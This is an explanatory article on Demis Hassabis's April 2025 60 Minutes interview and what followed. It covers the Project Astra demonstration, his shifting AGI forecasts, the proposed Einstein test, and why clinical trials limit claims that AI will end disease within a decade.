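# Demis Hassabis on 60 Minutes, April 2025

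## The broadcast and the Project Astra demonstration

60 Minutes, an American television programme on CBS, broadcast Scott Pelley's interview with Demis Hassabis on 20 April 2025. Hassabis, a British computer scientist, then ran Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was five to ten years away, and that AI might end disease within about a decade. He also said he worried about misuse of the technology and about keeping control of it. Between parts of the interview, DeepMind's staff showed Pelley their work, mainly Project Astra, a prototype assistant that sees through a camera, listens and talks in real time.

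The YouTube version of the segment, 60 Minutes' *What's next for AI at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence lab* (2025), runs for 14 minutes and one second. The segment aired second of three, between reports on bird flu and monarch butterflies, and CBS's episode guide lists a repeat on 3 August 2025. Pelley filmed at DeepMind's headquarters in London, where he had first interviewed Hassabis in 2023. He has reported for 60 Minutes since 2004. His biography in CBS News' *A tech CEO who may hold the cards of our future* focuses on wars and presidents, so he came to the subject as a general reporter.

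Hassabis, then 48, had studied at Cambridge, MIT and Harvard and holds a doctorate in neuroscience. He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. He became known outside AI for two of the company's systems. AlphaGo became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, in 2016, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years, according to the biographical note to Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group.

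Hassabis is no longer chief executive of Google DeepMind. He and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced changes to the Google DeepMind teams on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). According to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and took a new post as Alphabet's chief scientist. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-discovery company he founded in 2021. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory and reports to Pichai. In a message quoted by 9to5Google (2026), Hassabis said the move would give him "time and space to focus on the big picture". Nolan (2026), however, reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that it followed delays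 to models and a string of prominent departures.

CBS gave its audience more than one definition of AGI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to “radical abundance”* reprinted the opening of Pelley's script, which describes "a silicon intellect as versatile as a human but with superhuman speed and knowledge". CBS News' trailer, *Demis Hassabis*, described AI that might prove as versatile and creative as a human brain. Its written article, *What's next in artificial intelligence*, refers to computers with "human-level cognitive abilities". Predicting when a machine will equal people is different from predicting when one will match their versatility and far exceed their speed and knowledge, and a viewer could not have told which Hassabis had in mind.

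### What Astra did

Astra greeted Pelley with "Hello, Scott. It's nice to see you again." This greeting was the part of the demonstration furthest from what the public could use. 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind on what's next for Gemini, AGI, and AI self-awareness* explained that Astra, then open only to a group of trusted testers, remembered key details from earlier conversations and about ten minutes of the current one. Gemini Live, the spoken-conversation mode of Google's Gemini assistant, could not greet a returning user that way.

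Pelley then showed the Astra app artworks chosen by the 60 Minutes team rather than by DeepMind. Astra identified the paintings and answered questions about them. One was *Automat* by the American painter Edward Hopper, in which a woman sits alone at a café table at night with a cup of coffee. Astra described her as "contemplative". When Pelley pressed for more, it made up a story set on a chilly evening, "a Tuesday, perhaps", about a woman perhaps called Eleanor who was melancholy about an uncertain future and "the weight of unfulfilled dreams".

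TechRadar's *3 things we learned from this interview with Google Deepmind's CEO* credited Astra with reading the woman's body language, but the test cannot show whether Astra saw sadness in the figure or recognised a famous painting and produced the sort of thing people say about it. Hopper painted *Automat* in 1927, it is one of his best-known works, and people have written about the woman's loneliness for decades. A model trained on a large part of the web's text will have processed a good deal of that commentary. A photograph taken by one of the crew that morning would have made a more informative test. Astra also seated Eleanor in a "diner", but an automat was a self-service restaurant where customers took their food from coin-operated compartments. The slip is trivial in fiction, though it suggests a story about a generic Hopper woman more than a close look at this one.

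VentureBeat (2025) reported another exchange, in which Astra was asked whether it was growing bored, and took the reply as a sign of sensitivity to tone. That is a fair description of the output, but people often answer such questions tactfully, and a model that has learned from human conversation can do the same whether or not it has anything like boredom.

Pelley then tried Astra through a pair of glasses that looked almost ordinary. When he asked what he was looking at, Astra identified Coal Drops Yard, a shopping district near King's Cross in London, and gave some background on it. Accounts differ on whether he also viewed the paintings through the glasses. TechRadar reports that he did, while CBS's own article says he showed them to the app, and 9to5Google mentions only a brief demonstration of the glasses. CBS's account is the most reliable because CBS made the film.

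Much of the rest was more available to the public than it probably looked on television. Some weeks earlier, Google had added live camera and screen sharing to Gemini as a paid feature, and by the time of the broadcast it had made both free to all Android users, as TechRadar noted. A viewer with an Android phone could have pointed it at a print of *Automat* that evening and asked similar questions, but would not have had the memory, the glasses, or an assistant that could carry out errands.

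The errands came up when Pelley discussed Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. DeepMind was training Gemini to act as well as answer questions, for example by booking tickets and shopping online. 9to5Google guessed that this referred to Project Mariner, a Google prototype for operating a web browser. Pichai had already promised to bring Mariner to Gemini that year.

Google has since released much of this. It extended free camera sharing in Gemini Live to iPhones in May 2025, and in August it let Gemini draw on a user's past chats. In November it launched Gemini Agent for American subscribers to its most expensive plan. The agent works through tasks such as finding and booking a rental car, and asks the user to confirm before it buys anything. The glasses have taken longer. Google said in December 2025 that the first pairs would arrive during 2026, and at the end of January *Google DeepMind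 CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) still described them as a bet. Kantrowitz also listed better memory among the research problems Hassabis's team would be working on. The friendly greeting does not show that this problem is solved, because an assistant can produce one from a few saved notes about the user.

### Robots and self-awareness

DeepMind's staff also showed Pelley Veo 2, which generates video, and Genie 2, which turns a single still image into a scene that a user can move through. Veo 2 produced a flying dog with flapping wings; two years earlier, the laboratory's video models had struggled to keep a dog's legs attached to its body. Genie 2 generates the parts of a scene that the image doesn't show, and in the demonstration it turned a photograph of a waterfall into something like a level of a video game. DeepMind uses such scenes to train other AI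 systems, which can fail in them thousands of times without causing physical damage.

The segment then turned to robots. In the demonstration, a robot was given a deliberately indirect instruction about a block whose colour comes from mixing yellow and blue, so it had to work out that the answer was green before it could look for the block. An industrial robot that follows a fixed program cannot do this, because no one has told it which block to take. But the puzzle was very easy and the table was tidy, so the demonstration is little evidence of how a robot would cope in a kitchen. Hassabis expected robotics to have "a breakthrough moment in the next couple of years", with robots, "maybe" humanoid, beginning to do useful work.

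Hassabis was more careful about self-awareness than most of the coverage. Pelley asked whether DeepMind was working on a self-aware system. Hassabis said that none of today's systems "to me feel self-aware", that people should talk to them and decide for themselves, and that machine self-awareness was possible in theory. He said it was not an explicit goal of his but might "happen implicitly", because a useful assistant has to understand the difference between itself and others, and he thought something like self-awareness probably begins there. He advised building intelligent tools first and using them to advance neuroscience before crossing the threshold to self-awareness.

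He also argued that people regard each other as conscious both because they behave alike and because they are made of the same material. A machine could one day behave as people do, but it would run on silicon and so never share their material. If so, behaviour alone does not settle whether a machine has the sensations that people have. The argument removes one reason for believing that a machine is conscious but gives no reason to believe that it isn't, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks the material makes no difference.

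CBS's article reports that no present system feels self-aware, but omits Hassabis's "to me" and his invitation to disagree. VentureBeat put the phrase "squishy carbon matter" in quotation marks, but in the fuller quotation that 9to5Google printed, Hassabis spoke of "the same carbon matter with our squishy brains". The meaning is much the same, but the discrepancy is a reason to be wary of short quotations from the interview in second-hand reports.

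### How the systems learn

In its article, CBS incorrectly writes that Hassabis is often surprised by what AI systems can do because the programs are "sent out onto the internet for months to learn for themselves" and can return with unexpected skills. CBS presents this as a paraphrase of Hassabis, but nothing in the quotation that follows supports it.

Engineers collect the data used to train a model. They gather web pages, books, computer code and, for a model like Gemini, also images, audio and video, then filter this material and cut it into small units called tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. The model begins as an enormous set of numbers with random values. The training software has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, measures the error, and shifts each number very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this over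 trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips in data centres. The "months" in CBS's sentence is about right. Afterwards the developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts, then stop changing the numbers and release it. A finished chatbot can look things up on the web while it answers, and developers train some models to operate browsers, but in neither case does the program explore the web on its own and become more capable as a result.

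Hassabis said that his researchers have theories about which capabilities a system will have, and try to build for them, but that what it picks up from the data is a matter of training. "We don't program that in," he said. This is true. Suppose that some of the collected web pages carry a recipe in French followed by the same recipe in English. A model that can translate between the two languages will predict the English half better, so the repeated small adjustments made in training push it towards translation, though no engineer wrote a rule for it. Training on a large body of data pushes the model in countless such directions at once, and nobody can list in advance which of them will produce a usable skill. The skills can surprise the people who built the system, but they still come from the data.

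Hassabis added that the system "learns like a human being would learn". The comparison was looser than it needed to be, because people keep learning all their lives, while a released model's weights stay fixed after training. Nine months later, he told Kantrowitz that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet".

### The quarrel over the 2023 segment

CBS had less excuse for the internet sentence because Pelley had been criticized over the same subject before. In an April 2023 60 Minutes report on Google's AI work, he said that some systems were "teaching themselves skills that they aren't expected to have". As an example, he said that one program had not been trained to know Bengali but had "adapted on its own" to it. James Manyika, a Google vice president, told him that after very little prompting the program could "now translate all of Bengali".

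The program was PaLM, the model behind Google's chatbot of the time, and its training data included Bengali text. BuzzFeed News reported the objections. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team who was then at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to a paper by Google's own researchers that put Bengali at 0.026 per cent of PaLM's training data. Of 780 billion tokens, that is around 200 million, still a large amount of text. Mitchell called the segment "disinformation" that served Google's public relations. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" could mean and how anyone had tested it. She worried more that if executives persuade the public that these systems acquire mysterious powers, regulation becomes harder to write and the companies become harder to hold responsible.

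Google's spokesperson, Jason Post, replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said it had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or answer questions. This claim is defensible and much narrower than Pelley's, but it still needs qualification. Pichai had said in 2022 that PaLM had never been given parallel sentences in Bengali and English. In 2023, however, the Google researchers Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster searched PaLM's training data and found more than 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages, which had entered unintentionally with the ordinary web text. The critics were therefore right about what CBS broadcast, and Google was right that a model can learn a skill no one set out to teach it.

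The 2025 report deserves some of the same criticism, but much less. The line about programs going out onto the internet again suggests a machine that educates itself, and this time CBS associated that idea with Hassabis. DeepMind again supplied the systems and the setting. The published accounts of the segment mention no outside researcher who could have explained what showing the system a famous painting does and doesn't test. Pelley's script also introduces Hassabis as "a genius who may hold the cards of our future", which doesn't suggest that hard questions will follow. But nothing in the 2025 report is as plainly false as the Bengali claim. Hassabis named data and training as the source of unplanned skills, volunteered that current systems lack imagination, and declined to call them conscious. A viewer who listened to him and ignored the narration would have been fairly well informed.

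### The press and Srinivas's praise

Coverage in the technology press was mostly favorable. TechRadar's reporter thought Astra might be the key to good smart glasses, and briefly mentioned privacy and battery life. 9to5Google examined the footage for hints of coming features. VentureBeat published a long, admiring summary that included Hassabis's worries about safety.

General outlets focused on the medical claim and dropped some of Hassabis's hedges. Asked whether AI could end all disease, he had said he thought it was within reach, adding, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Business Today's headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), used "could" but omitted "maybe" and "or so" and added "just". The full quotation appears further down the page. Analytics India Magazine's report of the prediction also used "could" and omitted "maybe" and "or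 so".

The best-known endorsement came from Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity. In a post on 21 April, reproduced by LatestLY, he called Hassabis a genius who "should be given all resources in the world to make this happen". Hassabis thanked him. Business Today's reporter found the praise unexpected because the two companies compete. It is perhaps less surprising given that the head of any AI company gains when the public believes that AI will cure disease, and Srinivas gave no reasons for thinking that it would.

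The AGI date changed in a similar way. VentureBeat asked in a subheading whether AGI might come "as soon as 2030", and attributed that date to Hassabis in the text beneath. His estimate of five to ten years from April 2025 gives a range of 2030 to 2035, so the subheading included only the earliest year.

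## The forecast of AGI in five to ten years

Hassabis said he expected AGI between 2030 and 2035 because the field was "on some kind of exponential curve of improvement", CBS News reported. He said the field's recent success had attracted more attention, resources and talent, which were speeding up progress.

This argument supports fast progress more than a particular date, because Hassabis didn't say what the exponential curve measures or how far up it AGI lies. He explained more a year later to Harry Stebbings, host of the podcast 20VC, in an interview transcribed by Versolexis. When he and Shane Legg started DeepMind in 2010, they extrapolated the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, and predicted that AGI would take about 20 years. Hassabis thought they were "pretty much on track". The forecast therefore seems to go back to a 2010 projection of about 2030, the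 near end of the range he gave CBS.

He also told Stebbings that the jumps between generations of models had shrunk and that progress of this kind was "not continuing to be exponential", though the returns were still substantial. Both remarks can be true if each extra chip adds a little less improvement but companies buy so many more chips that the field keeps accelerating. That acceleration would depend on spending, which can't keep multiplying indefinitely.

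Some of the confusion in the coverage probably began with a separate question. According to 9to5Google, 60 Minutes asked Hassabis what things would look like in 2030, and he described a system that understands a person's surroundings in a deep and nuanced way. That sounds like a much better Project Astra, and nothing in the description requires original thought, which Hassabis considers essential to AGI. Yet fast-feed's *Google DeepMind CEO and AI Nobel winner Demis Hassabis*, a machine-written summary of VentureBeat's report, repeated its 2030 date for AGI without the rest of the range.

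Hassabis was less certain than his five-to-ten-year range suggests. A week after the broadcast, Perrigo (2025) quoted him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* as saying that his estimate was "like a probability distribution" and that an earlier arrival wouldn't surprise him. In June 2025, he put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at "maybe 50%" in WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI*. On the plainest reading, that leaves an even chance that AGI arrives after 2035.

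### His bar for AGI

Hassabis says an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He uses that standard because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. A system could do most office work and write excellent software without meeting that standard.

Many people set a lower bar for AGI than Hassabis does. Perrigo put to him the view that AGI means doing economically valuable work better or more cheaply than people. Ng (2026), an AI researcher who has proposed his own test, thinks the public expects AGI to do most or all knowledge work. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, limits his working definition to human-like performance "in a range of digital settings" and says that some systems already meet it to some extent. Because definitions differ, two people could agree on what machines will be able to do each year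 and still give AGI dates several years apart. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 程 (2026) joked in October that AGI had already arrived next door the month before.

Hassabis proposed a test for AGI that became known as the Einstein test. In the version he gave in India in February 2026, quoted by The Asia Business Daily, an AI system would be trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*, a company blog post, traces the test to a talk at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on 17 February. Hassabis had raised the idea earlier, when he asked Perrigo whether an AI could have found general relativity with the information Einstein had.

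In a second version, the cut-off is 1901 and the target is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. 程 also dates this version to February 2026, but the cut-off in the direct quotation from that month is 1911.

The cutoff year changes what the test measures. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, realised that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and worked out from this that the sun should bend starlight. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would have all of that in its data, and would mainly need to find the right mathematics to complete general relativity. A system trained only up to 1901 would have to give up absolute time without anyone having suggested it.

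Either version would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a failure might only show that the model was weak. A success would be suspect if the training data included even a few later documents. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Hassabis is comparing machines with the best that human minds have done, so a system could fail his test and still be more capable than nearly everyone.

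### Solving problems and posing them

In 2025, Hassabis thought the main thing AI systems lacked was imagination. He told Pelley that one could still think of them as "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there", and that they couldn't yet come up with a new question, conjecture or hypothesis. He was more specific with Perrigo, saying he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, but that coming up with equally interesting conjectures would be harder.

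Hassabis's prediction about the prize problem came true in less than 17 months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that solutions to the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite, under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

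The part of the 2025 remark about an average of human knowledge is out of date, because such an average could not have settled a question that no human had settled. The complaint about new questions has held up better, because people posed this problem and also chose the problems behind the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

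At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave a reason to expect this unevenness. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their output can be verified, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to test it. Developers can have a model attempt a proof many thousands of times and reward the attempts that a proof checker accepts, but no program can check whether a question was worth asking. Hassabis called coming up with a question or theory "much much harder" than solving an existing problem, and thought that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. In June, 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) reported his view that AI's next hurdle was to start asking questions.

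The distinction is less clean than he makes it sound, though. Anyone who writes a long proof has to guess at intermediate statements and decide which to pursue, which is posing questions on a small scale. And sometimes people ask a question whose right answer isn't among their guesses. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Andreas Maier noted in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

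This result bears on the most developed argument that AI would fail the Einstein test, which appeared in July in 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026). The essay considers the 1901 version of the test and argues that Einstein reached special relativity by rejecting a premise, not by filling a gap in existing knowledge. The premise was absolute time, which other physicists relied on to judge whether an answer was reasonable. In the essay's account, a language model learns what counts as reasonable from its training data. It might identify the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and might even list "abandon absolute time" among a hundred options, but it would have no grounds for picking that option and no drive of its own to pursue it.

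The matrix result counts somewhat against this, since the model proved something that many experts did not expect. But it worked within accepted mathematics, and a checker could confirm the exponent, whereas no such checker existed for special relativity in 1905. 虎嗅网's argument therefore still gives reason to doubt that a model could choose between theories, though the evidence does not justify its flat "no".

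Computers could already produce new conjectures in the 1980s, when a program called Graffiti generated them in graph theory and mathematicians published papers on some of them. Hassabis asked Perrigo for a "worthy" conjecture, though, and people often need years to find out whether a question was a good one. If an AI system posed a worthy conjecture tomorrow, its worth could easily go unrecognized until after the dates he now gives for AGI.

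Hassabis told Stebbings in April 2026 that, besides lacking continual learning, AI systems planned poorly over long periods and could fail at simple things when someone rephrased a question. He put the chance that AGI needs a further breakthrough at about 50/50.

### How the date moved

Hassabis's forecasts have shortened less steadily than several outlets suggest. 程 describes them as going from five to ten years, to three to five, and then to two to three. But Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, shows him already talking of a few years in May 2023. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, quotes him as saying "probably three to five years", apparently in January 2025. If that date is right, his forecast had lengthened by the time he told 60 Minutes five to ten years, three months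 later.

He kept to five to ten years at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September 2025. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator reminded him that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, covering his interview with Kantrowitz that month, reported that he expected AGI in five to ten years at the earliest. These two forecasts don't fit together well, because if the earliest date is 2031, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 should be close to zero. In February, IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) reported his estimate as five to eight years.

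Sources also disagree about what Hassabis said at Stanford. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he said "three to five years" there in June. In the transcript of a May conversation that McDowell (2026) published on 18 June, he instead says AGI is a few years away, "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". The machine transcription evidently split "2030" into two numbers.

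Hassabis gave his latest figure in an October interview with WSJ Magazine, which Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

| Date | Occasion | Forecast | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (probably) | Interview quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
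| April 2025 | 60 Minutes | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| June 2025 | WIRED | Maybe a 50% chance in five to ten years | Even odds by 2030–2035 |
| September 2025 | All-In Summit | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by the end of 2030 |
| January 2026 | Interview with Kantrowitz | Five to ten years at the earliest | 2031–2036 |
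| February 2026 | New Delhi | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| April 2026 | 20VC | "Very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 (published in June) | Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | WSJ Magazine | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Some of the change reflects the eighteen months between the 60 Minutes broadcast and the WSJ interview. An unchanged forecast would have been 3.5 to 8.5 years in October 2026, but Hassabis said two to three. The near end therefore moved 1.5 years closer than elapsed time accounts for, and the far end 5.5 years closer.

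The range also shrank from five years to one, which is the bigger revision because it means he has largely stopped allowing for delay. The whole range now falls before 2030, which was the earliest date in his 60 Minutes forecast and the middle of the one he gave at Stanford. In April 2026 he had told Stebbings that his expectations hadn't really changed since 2010, but the new forecast departs from them.

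The published accounts of the WSJ interview give little reason for the change. 澎湃新闻 suggests that it was based partly on the progress of Isomorphic Labs, but cites only a funding round, plans for a first clinical trial and the accuracy of a drug-design system. None of these is much evidence that a general system is close. The mathematics results would be a better reason, though by Hassabis's own standard they show the easier half of what he was waiting for.

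### Rivals, sceptics and the motive to be early

In April 2025 Hassabis was more cautious than the other laboratory heads. Perrigo reminded him that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, expected AGI within Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, and that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thought it could come as early as 2026. "Ultra-short, right?" Hassabis said. Asked at Davos nine months later about his forecast of a model with a Nobel laureate's ability across many fields by 2026 or 2027, Amodei said he didn't think the forecast would prove "that far off". He expected models that write code and do AI research to speed up the development of their successors. Hassabis was still unsure whether that loop could close without human involvement.

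Forecasts from outside the companies varied much more. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published a few weeks before the broadcast, had AI surpassing people at almost everything by the end of 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Those researchers answered before the results of 2026 and would probably give earlier dates today, but 2047 is much later than Hassabis's range.

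Sceptics point to the gap between what he says is missing and how soon he expects it. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls it remarkable that he described systems as "pretty far away" from inventive thought and then, almost immediately, predicted AGI in three to five years. Zaruko admires the Einstein test but takes it as a reason to expect AGI to take decades. The first objection has some force, since Hassabis has never explained in detail how the missing ability will arrive on schedule. However, the same could have been said of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and he was right about that.

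AGI is the industry's eternal promise and a "fig leaf" for burning billions of dollars, according to heise online. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, was similarly sceptical of Hassabis's claim that AGI would let people begin colonising the galaxy in 2030, which would require AGI to arrive at the very start of his five-to-ten-year range. Hassabis himself is quick to call out people who hype AI for business reasons, according to Kantrowitz (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. He told Perrigo that some had watered down the definition of AGI, perhaps to raise money, and said at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain".

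In April 2025, Hassabis gave a later date for AGI than his competitors did, which is some evidence that he wasn't trying to excite investors. Google could also pay for DeepMind out of its own profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money. But he could be more restrained than people with the same incentive or a stronger one and still be biased. His forecast could be biased even if he was sincere, because people who believe that AGI is achievable soon are more likely to found companies to build it, and Hassabis has been working towards it for more than 30 years.

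The defence is weaker for his current forecast of late 2028 to late 2029. That range overlaps with the end of the period Altman gave, so Hassabis is no longer clearly the more cautious of the two. He no longer runs the laboratory, but as Alphabet's chief scientist he still has an interest in the company's AI looking close to its goal.

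## The end of disease and radical abundance

Hassabis gave Pelley two versions of his claim about ending disease. In one, which headlines trimmed, he said "maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not". In the other, VentureBeat reported, he said "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease", with no date. Hardly anyone would object to the undated version as a hope, but the dated one is a forecast for about 2035, and by saying "I don't see why not" he leaves doubters to name the obstacles.

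Hassabis has continued to give both an open-ended timescale and a ten-year one. Feedbagel's *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"* quotes him at Google's 2026 developer conference as hoping to solve all disease "one day". A machine-generated interview summary from Summify reports that he repeated the ten-year claim. In June 2026, the introduction to his interview with Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)*, still gave the timescale as "within a decade", which would move the deadline to 2036 if the decade is counted from then.

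It is also unclear whether success would mean a treatment for every disease, a cure for every disease or no disease at all, which are very different outcomes. People have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox.

### From protein shapes to drugs

The argument starts with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its folded shape largely determines which other molecules can attach to it. Laboratories used to find a shape mostly by crystallising the protein and scattering X-rays off it, which could take years. AlphaFold starts from the sequence of amino acids and compares it with related sequences from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together as species evolve probably touch in the folded protein. The model combines these clues with what it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters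 had already worked out, and predicts where each part of the chain will sit.

DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict about 200 million protein structures in a year. Hassabis said this would otherwise have taken "a billion years of PhD time", according to Business Today. That is five years of a doctoral student's time per structure, though nobody would have attempted most of them.

The predictions are very useful, but they have gaps. Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) that AlphaFold's predictions were confident for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, and very confident for 36%. Much of the rest probably has no fixed shape to predict. Proteins also move, and some have pockets that open only when another molecule is present.

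Hassabis then linked structure to function, and function to "what goes wrong in disease". A protein's shape is a good clue to its function if the protein resembles one that biologists already understand. It is a much weaker clue to which tissues make the protein, what else depends on it, or what happens to a patient when a drug blocks it.

Sickle-cell disease shows how long developing treatments can take even after the cause is known. Biologists have known since the 1950s that a change to one amino acid in haemoglobin causes the disease, and have had haemoglobin's structure since about 1960. Regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment for it in 2023. A drug called voxelotor did what Hassabis describes, binding to a chosen part of the haemoglobin molecule, and American regulators approved it in 2019 because it raised patients' haemoglobin levels. Although the disease is about as well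 understood as any, and the drug bound to its target, Pfizer withdrew it in 2024 after data suggested more pain crises and deaths among patients taking it.

The last step is to design a molecule that will "bind to the right part of the surface of the protein", as Hassabis put it. AI has become much better at this. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with drug-like molecules, DNA and RNA. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs said that a newer system, IsoDDE, bridges the "gap between structure prediction and real-world drug discovery". On the test cases least like its training data, IsoDDE placed a small molecule accurately about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). IsoDDE also estimates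 how tightly the molecule will bind. A molecule that fits its target well may still fail as a drug, because it must also survive digestion, reach the right tissue and leave the liver and heart unharmed.

### Ten years of trials

Hassabis told 60 Minutes that it takes ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI could "maybe reduce that down from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks", CBS News reported. But ten years is roughly the length of the whole development process, most of which is spent testing the drug in people. Getting from a biological target to a molecule ready for safety studies usually takes three to five years, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. This is the only part that better design alone could shrink to weeks.

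The American trade group BIO and two data firms, Informa and QLS, published average durations and success rates for clinical trials in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it in large numbers of patients.

| Stage | Average length | Share of drugs that move on |
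|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 8% |

If an AI system had started work on the day of the broadcast, finished a molecule in four weeks, and sent it straight into phase I without the usual animal studies, the drug would still not reach patients until late 2035 at average speed, so not even one complete round would fit into ten years.

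The timeline is worse for anyone hoping to learn from failure, since most drugs fail in phase II. The first phase II result would arrive in early 2031. If the drug had failed, the system could design a replacement within weeks, but the replacement's phase II result would not come until 2037, so researchers would get only one such result in the decade. Cutting design to a few weeks, from three to five years, is still a large gain because it shortens the whole path by between a fifth and a third.

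AI might also design drugs that fail less often. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase I and about 40% in phase II, though few had reached phase II. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18% of drugs entering trials would win approval instead of 8%, so a company would need about six candidates for each approved drug instead of thirteen. Each candidate would still spend as long in trials.

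Some medicines are developed faster than average. Covid-19 vaccines went from a published virus genome to authorisation in under a year, because governments paid for the stages to overlap and the virus was so common that trials quickly recorded enough infections. Trials of drugs meant to slow Alzheimer's disease take longer because researchers have to wait for patients to decline.

Companies can also run trials side by side, so a good enough design system could in principle send a candidate for every disease into phase I in the same year. This is the strongest argument for the ten-year claim. But there are at least 7,000 rare diseases alone, and at thirteen candidates for each success, finding a drug for each disease would mean testing about 90,000 candidates, while American regulators approve around 50 new drugs a year.

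### The critics and the platform

Several critics made the point about trials. The Atlantic did so within days of the broadcast, objecting that AI cannot simulate the trials a drug has to pass. Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen, who both write about medical progress, look beyond the design of molecules to the testing that follows in their podcast episode *Will AI solve medicine?*

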